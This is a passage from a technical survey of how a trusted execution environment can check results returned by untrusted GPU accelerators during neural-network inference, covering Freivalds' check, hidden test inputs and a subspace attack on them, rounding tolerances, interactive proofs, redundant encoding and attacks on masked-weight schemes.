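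With verification alone, Slalom ran 6 to 20 times as fast as running the whole network in the enclave, but the standard MobileNet, which has small layers, ran only 3.6 times as fast. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a design that uses a secure module to support cryptographic protocols. The design includes Freivalds' check as an option, but all the evaluated configurations leave it off because reading small matrices can take longer than multiplying them.

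### Keeping the secret useful

The TEE can reuse s because correct results reveal nothing about it, but false results can leak information about s. Suppose the TEE checks results modulo 101 and keeps using s = (1, 2) after rejecting a bad one. The attacker could try the errors (0, −1), (1, −1), (2, −1) and so on. One of the 101 possibilities must pass, here (2, −1), and every multiple of it passes too. Merbaum and colleagues list this kind of leakage as a weakness of Slalom's stored secret.

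Slalom's protocol stops at the first failed check, so the attacker effectively gets one attempt. But the device's owner can restart the TEE, so the TEE should draw a new s and recompute Ws after any failure. With two repetitions, each attempt then has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding.

The TEE has to copy a result into its own memory, then check and use only that copy. If it checked the result in shared memory and read it again later, the attacker could replace it with a false one in between. The function secret sharing design likewise fixes the result before it derives the random challenge, and later steps may read only the fixed version.

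Merbaum and colleagues' system, Maverick, uses no lasting secret. For every result, it draws a new random column with only a few nonzero entries, so the check reads only a few outputs. On its own, this check would miss most small changes. For example, if the TEE checked 40 of 768 outputs and the attacker had altered one, it would miss the change about 95% of the time.

Maverick solves this with an error-correcting code, a fixed public matrix G that turns any nonzero error into a longer row with many nonzero entries. Because (xW)G = x(WG), the TEE can check the encoded outputs against columns of WG, which anyone can compute in advance. If at least a quarter of the encoded entries are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen entries are all correct is less than one in a trillion.

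WG is larger than W, but the TEE could keep WG in ordinary memory if it can detect changes to the data. The attacker would see which columns the TEE reads, but only after returning the result, which is too late to use this information. Checking with 100 columns takes about an eighth of the layer's multiplications at a width of 768, and less than a hundredth at 16,384.

### Checking masked weights

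The check works unchanged when the accelerator holds masked weights, since it still computes a matrix product. The TEE stores W̃s instead of Ws and tests whether ỹs = x̃(W̃s), where ỹ is the result the accelerator returns.

Suppose the TEE scales the two columns of the example by 5 and 3, so that W̃ has the rows (10, 3) and (35, 12). For x = (3, 5), the accelerator returns (205, 69). With s = (1, 2), the TEE has stored W̃s = (16, 59). It computes 3·16 + 5·59 = 343 and 205 + 2·69 = 343. Because the two values match, it accepts the result and divides by 5 and 3 to get (41, 23).

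A scheme that replaces its secrets needs a new W̃s for every new W̃. The TEE can avoid this by checking after restoration, because the true weights W, and so Ws, stay the same. Slalom checks after removing the input mask. Either way, someone with access to the weights must compute the stored column. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, notes that a cryptographic commitment to secret weights is not enough for an outside auditor to run the check. The TEE does not have this problem, because the developer gives it the weights or the stored columns.

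Freivalds' check covers one linear layer at a time, which is a problem for designs that leave several layers to the accelerator. Amulet, for example, exchanges data with the TEE only twice per inference and has the accelerator apply the activation functions, so the whole computation is not a matrix product. To use the check, the TEE would need every intermediate result and would have to redo the nonlinear steps, which would remove Amulet's main advantage.

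Verification is also not yet standard. According to Merbaum and colleagues, MOSAIC hides both the input and the model but does not verify what the accelerators return.

### Soter's hidden test inputs

Soter checks the accelerator by sending it test inputs whose correct outputs the enclave can work out cheaply in computation. For each operator on the GPU, the enclave computes the outputs for ten random inputs in advance. Whenever it sends real data to the GPU, it also sends a random linear combination of some of the ten inputs. The correct output is the same combination of the stored outputs, so the enclave can check the result without running the operator again.

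With the weight matrix above, suppose the enclave has stored the input (1, 2) with its output (16, 9) and the input (4, 1) with its output (15, 8). It draws the coefficients 2 and 3 and sends the GPU 2·(1, 2) + 3·(4, 1) = (14, 7). The GPU should return 2·(16, 9) + 3·(15, 8) = (77, 42).

Shen and colleagues apply this rule to every operator that Soter can scale, including ReLU, but it holds only for linear operators. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. An activation function computed on the GPU therefore needs a different test.

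In an experiment, Soter detected all 10,000 attacks that randomly changed the weights on the GPU, 99.9% of them within ten test inputs, and raised no false alarms. The checks took 10 to 12% of the running time on all six networks. However, changing the weights affects real and test inputs alike, so the experiment did not cover a smarter attacker who tries to recognize the test inputs, answer them correctly and tamper with the rest.

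Shen and colleagues anticipated this, so they mix the stored inputs afresh each time. As evidence that an attacker could not tell test inputs from normal data, they measured the distances between randomly sampled inputs and found the same bell-shaped distribution for both. But distances give little information about directions, and all the mixtures lie in the ten-dimensional subspace spanned by the stored inputs. The stored masks in the previous section have the same weakness.

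### Telling test inputs from real data

Saini and colleagues showed how an attacker can find that subspace by observation alone. The attacker doesn't know which recorded rows are test inputs, but independent runs have only the test inputs in common.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and the TEE has stored one test input, (1, 2, 2). The attacker records two sets of traffic:

- **Set A:** (2, 4, 4) and (1, 0, 3)
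- **Set B:** (3, 6, 6) and (0, 1, 5)

The rows in each set span a plane, and the two planes meet in a single line, the multiples of (1, 2, 2). When the TEE next sends (5, 10, 10) and (4, 1, 2), the attacker sees that the first is a multiple of (1, 2, 2) and answers it correctly. The second is not, so the attacker knows it is real data and can return anything for it.

With ten stored inputs, each set needs the traffic from slightly more than ten inferences. The attacker finds the overlap by solving a system of linear equations. In the tests, the attack always failed with fewer than ten samples per set and always succeeded with ten or more. Mixing a random selection of the stored inputs only raised the number of samples needed, and storing more inputs only slowed the attack. The attacker can also determine how many inputs the TEE has stored, because each new batch adds fewer new directions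 once the recorded test inputs fill their subspace.

Scaling the values that leave the enclave, as Soter does, would not prevent the attack, because multiplying a row by a number leaves it in the same subspace. Saini and colleagues say that TSQP uses the same mechanism and is vulnerable to the same attack.

The experiment simulated the protocol, with real activations drawn from a normal distribution, and did not attack Soter's own software. Activations in an actual network have more structure, which could help or hinder the attacker. For instance, they are never negative after a ReLU, while a random mixture often has negative entries, so an attacker might not need the subspace at all. But if activations from different runs share some directions, the overlap will also contain those directions. The attack should still work as long as most real rows lie partly outside the overlap.

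For the attack to work, the two sets must also leave part of the space unused. A 128-token prompt has 128 real rows, so eleven such prompts would fill a 768-dimensional space and hide the overlap. An attacker who controls the input can avoid this by sending very short prompts.

Freivalds' check avoids both weaknesses because it tests the real result and never sends s to the accelerator. It also takes less work: at a width of 768, mixing ten stored inputs and outputs takes 15,360 multiplications, five times as many as two repetitions of Freivalds' check, and the GPU has to process the extra input. TSQP's weights are already whole numbers, so the exact check should suit it well. Soter computes in floating point, which makes both kinds of check harder.

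### Rounding errors

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In the 32-bit format, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down each time. Adding 1 + 1 first gives 16,777,218. GPUs split long sums among many threads, and the order can change from one chip to another or between runs on the same chip. A correct result therefore rarely satisfies ys = x(Ws) exactly, so the TEE has to accept small differences.

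*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a method for checking hardware benchmarks, sets this tolerance at three times the difference measured for correct products on a given device and number format. In one example, a corrupted product had a relative difference of 0.00201, which exceeded the tolerance of 0.000606.

With a tolerance, errors that are small enough always pass the check, whereas in a finite field any false result has only a tiny chance of passing. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the check misses very small changes to a single entry of a product, catches some medium ones and catches all large ones. The paper's tests used 32-bit numbers, a tolerance of one part in 10,000 and 20 repetitions. The relative overhead fell as the matrices grew, as it does for the exact check.

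Low-precision formats give an attacker more room to change outputs undetected. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, rounding changes each output by roughly 0.16%, and the check adds up these errors over all the outputs of a layer. With 768 outputs of similar size, the combined error is about 28 times that of a single output. If the check tolerates three times the combined error, an attacker could, by this rough estimate, change a single output by about 13% without being caught.

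In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes can alter a model's answer, using ResNet-152, BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and Stable Diffusion on four types of GPU. For each operation, they compared a tolerance based on the worst rounding error that the arithmetic standard permits with one based on the range of differences they measured between GPUs. For the transformers, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

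The attacker used gradients to search for changes to intermediate values that would alter the answer while staying within the tolerance. Under the worst-case tolerances, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Under the measured tolerances, no attack succeeded on any model, even when the tolerances were made three times as wide, and there were no false alarms. These tolerances apply to all of an operation's output values, so the result does not carry over directly to Freivalds' check, which uses only a few sums.

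TAO also requires public weights, which a masked model lacks, and a challenger with hardware comparable to the provider's. The provider publishes a commitment to its result, and anyone who doubts it reruns the model and narrows the disagreement down to one operation. *VeriLLM* (2025) likewise has other machines recompute a language model's internal values and allows for harmless numerical noise. A small TEE cannot rerun the model, but it could use the idea of measured tolerances for each layer.

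Schemes that add one-time masks in a finite field avoid the rounding problem, because they have already converted the network to whole numbers. This conversion can have little effect on accuracy. Merbaum and colleagues used a 31-bit field and found that perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that only about a fifth of tokens matched in a word-for-word comparison, but that is a stricter test than perplexity, and they also used a smaller field.

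For SpliTEE, the check's tolerance would have to grow with the Gaussian noise that hides the inputs, so stronger privacy would let a tampering accelerator introduce larger errors without being detected.

### Interactive proofs

A client without secure hardware can ask the server to prove that it ran the network correctly. SafetyNets uses an interactive proof, in which the client sends random challenges that a server with a false result will almost certainly fail. The proof builds on the sum-check protocol, which lets the client check a long sum without adding up its terms.

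Suppose the server claims that the four values of g(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab, with a and b each 0 or 1, add up to 9. The exchange goes like this:

1. The server adds up over b only and sends the result as a formula in a, which is h(a) = 7a + 1. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The client picks a random number for a, say 5, and computes h(5) = 36. The server must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
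3. The server sends g(5, b) = 10 + 16b. The client checks that 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The client picks a random number for b, say 4, and computes 10 + 16·4 = 74. It then evaluates g(5, 4) itself and also gets 74.

A server that claimed 10 instead of 9 would have to send a different formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the client's random choice would almost certainly expose the difference. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. SafetyNets starts from the network's output and turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the previous layer, until it reaches the input, which the client knows.

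The client therefore never needs the intermediate results. For a speech network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units, the client and server exchanged less than 8 KB for a batch of 2,048 inputs. Verifying took the client 8 to 82 times less time than running the network, and the server did about 5% more work. The chance of accepting a false result was below 2^−30.

This suits a distant server better than a GPU in the same machine as the TEE, where saving computation matters more than saving communication. The proof works only for polynomials, so Ghodsi and colleagues had to replace ReLU with squaring and max pooling with sums. The client must also know the weights. Tramèr and Boneh found that running the same speech network directly in their enclave was over 200 times faster, processing more than 3,500 inputs per second compared with about 13 for SafetyNets.

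Newer proofs handle far larger models but are still slow. Merbaum and colleagues cite Anthropic's FlashProve, which took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token of Llama 4's reply to a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. With Maverick's checks and no input masks, a laptop or desktop received 7 to 33 verified tokens per second from the same model.

### Redundant encoding

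Another approach gives the accelerators redundant work and checks that their results are consistent. Suppose the input is x = (3, 5), the weight column is (2, 7) and the TEE picks a random row r = (1, 2). The TEE sends x + r to one GPU, x + 2r to another and x + 3r to a third, and they return 57, 73 and 89. The TEE recovers the true output from the first two results, as 2·57 − 73 = 41. It then uses the third to check that the first and last results add up to twice the middle one, as they do here (57 + 89 = 146 = 2·73). If one GPU altered its result, this equation would fail. In real use, the TEE would have to keep the coefficients secret, since GPUs that knew them could agree on errors that cancel.

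*DarKnight* (2022) encodes data inside the TEE in this general way, and is designed to detect false results even when malicious GPUs cooperate. On average, training was 6.5 times as fast as running entirely in the TEE, and inference was 12.5 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy. Encoding also removes the need to prepare rW in advance, so it suits training, where the weights keep changing.

DarKnight protects a user's data in the cloud but lets the GPUs see the weights. Its input privacy is also a poor fit for a customer's device, because one owner would see all the encoded inputs, which lie in the small space spanned by the true inputs and the noise. If only checking is needed, Freivalds' method does it without extra GPU work.

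### Whether checks would have stopped the attack on stored masks

Saini and colleagues attacked a TransLinkGuard-like system by passing the TEE rows of zeros and rows with a single 1 in place of real activations. At the dimensions of LLaMA-3 8B, they needed 14,346 of these queries to recover one layer's secret order. A TEE that checked where the activations came from would reject these queries.

The TEE would have to check much more than one matrix product. In a LLaMA layer, the activations depend on products with six weight matrices, two attention products, normalization, softmax and an activation function, and the accelerator computes all of these in this design. The TEE would have to run Freivalds' check on each product and redo the nonlinear steps for every layer back to the user's prompt. Its online work would then be about the same as that of Slalom's TEE, far more than the 0.1% of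 operations that Li and colleagues report for TransLinkGuard.

Even then, the checks would only slow the attacker down. As described earlier, an attacker who only watches could probably learn the masks' subspace from repeated prompts and then solve for the order from about 14,000 tokens of ordinary text. Saini and colleagues measured 18 tokens per second for the protected 8-billion-parameter model, so that many tokens would take about 13 minutes.

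The attack also has the accelerator return false products to find how the TEE shuffles the layer's output. Freivalds' check on that layer would catch this, but the attacker probably doesn't need the false products. Once the rows of W are back in order, the attacker can compute the true output from the plain activations and compare it with the shuffled one.

Saini and colleagues did not analyze defenses that look for suspicious behavior, such as repeated rows of zeros. They argue that such defenses could make the attack harder but would not fix the flaw. An attacker who uses only ordinary text would be hard to spot. In a language model, the activations for each token depend only on the text up to that point. Many chat applications start every conversation with the same instructions, so those conversations repeat the same activations under different masks.
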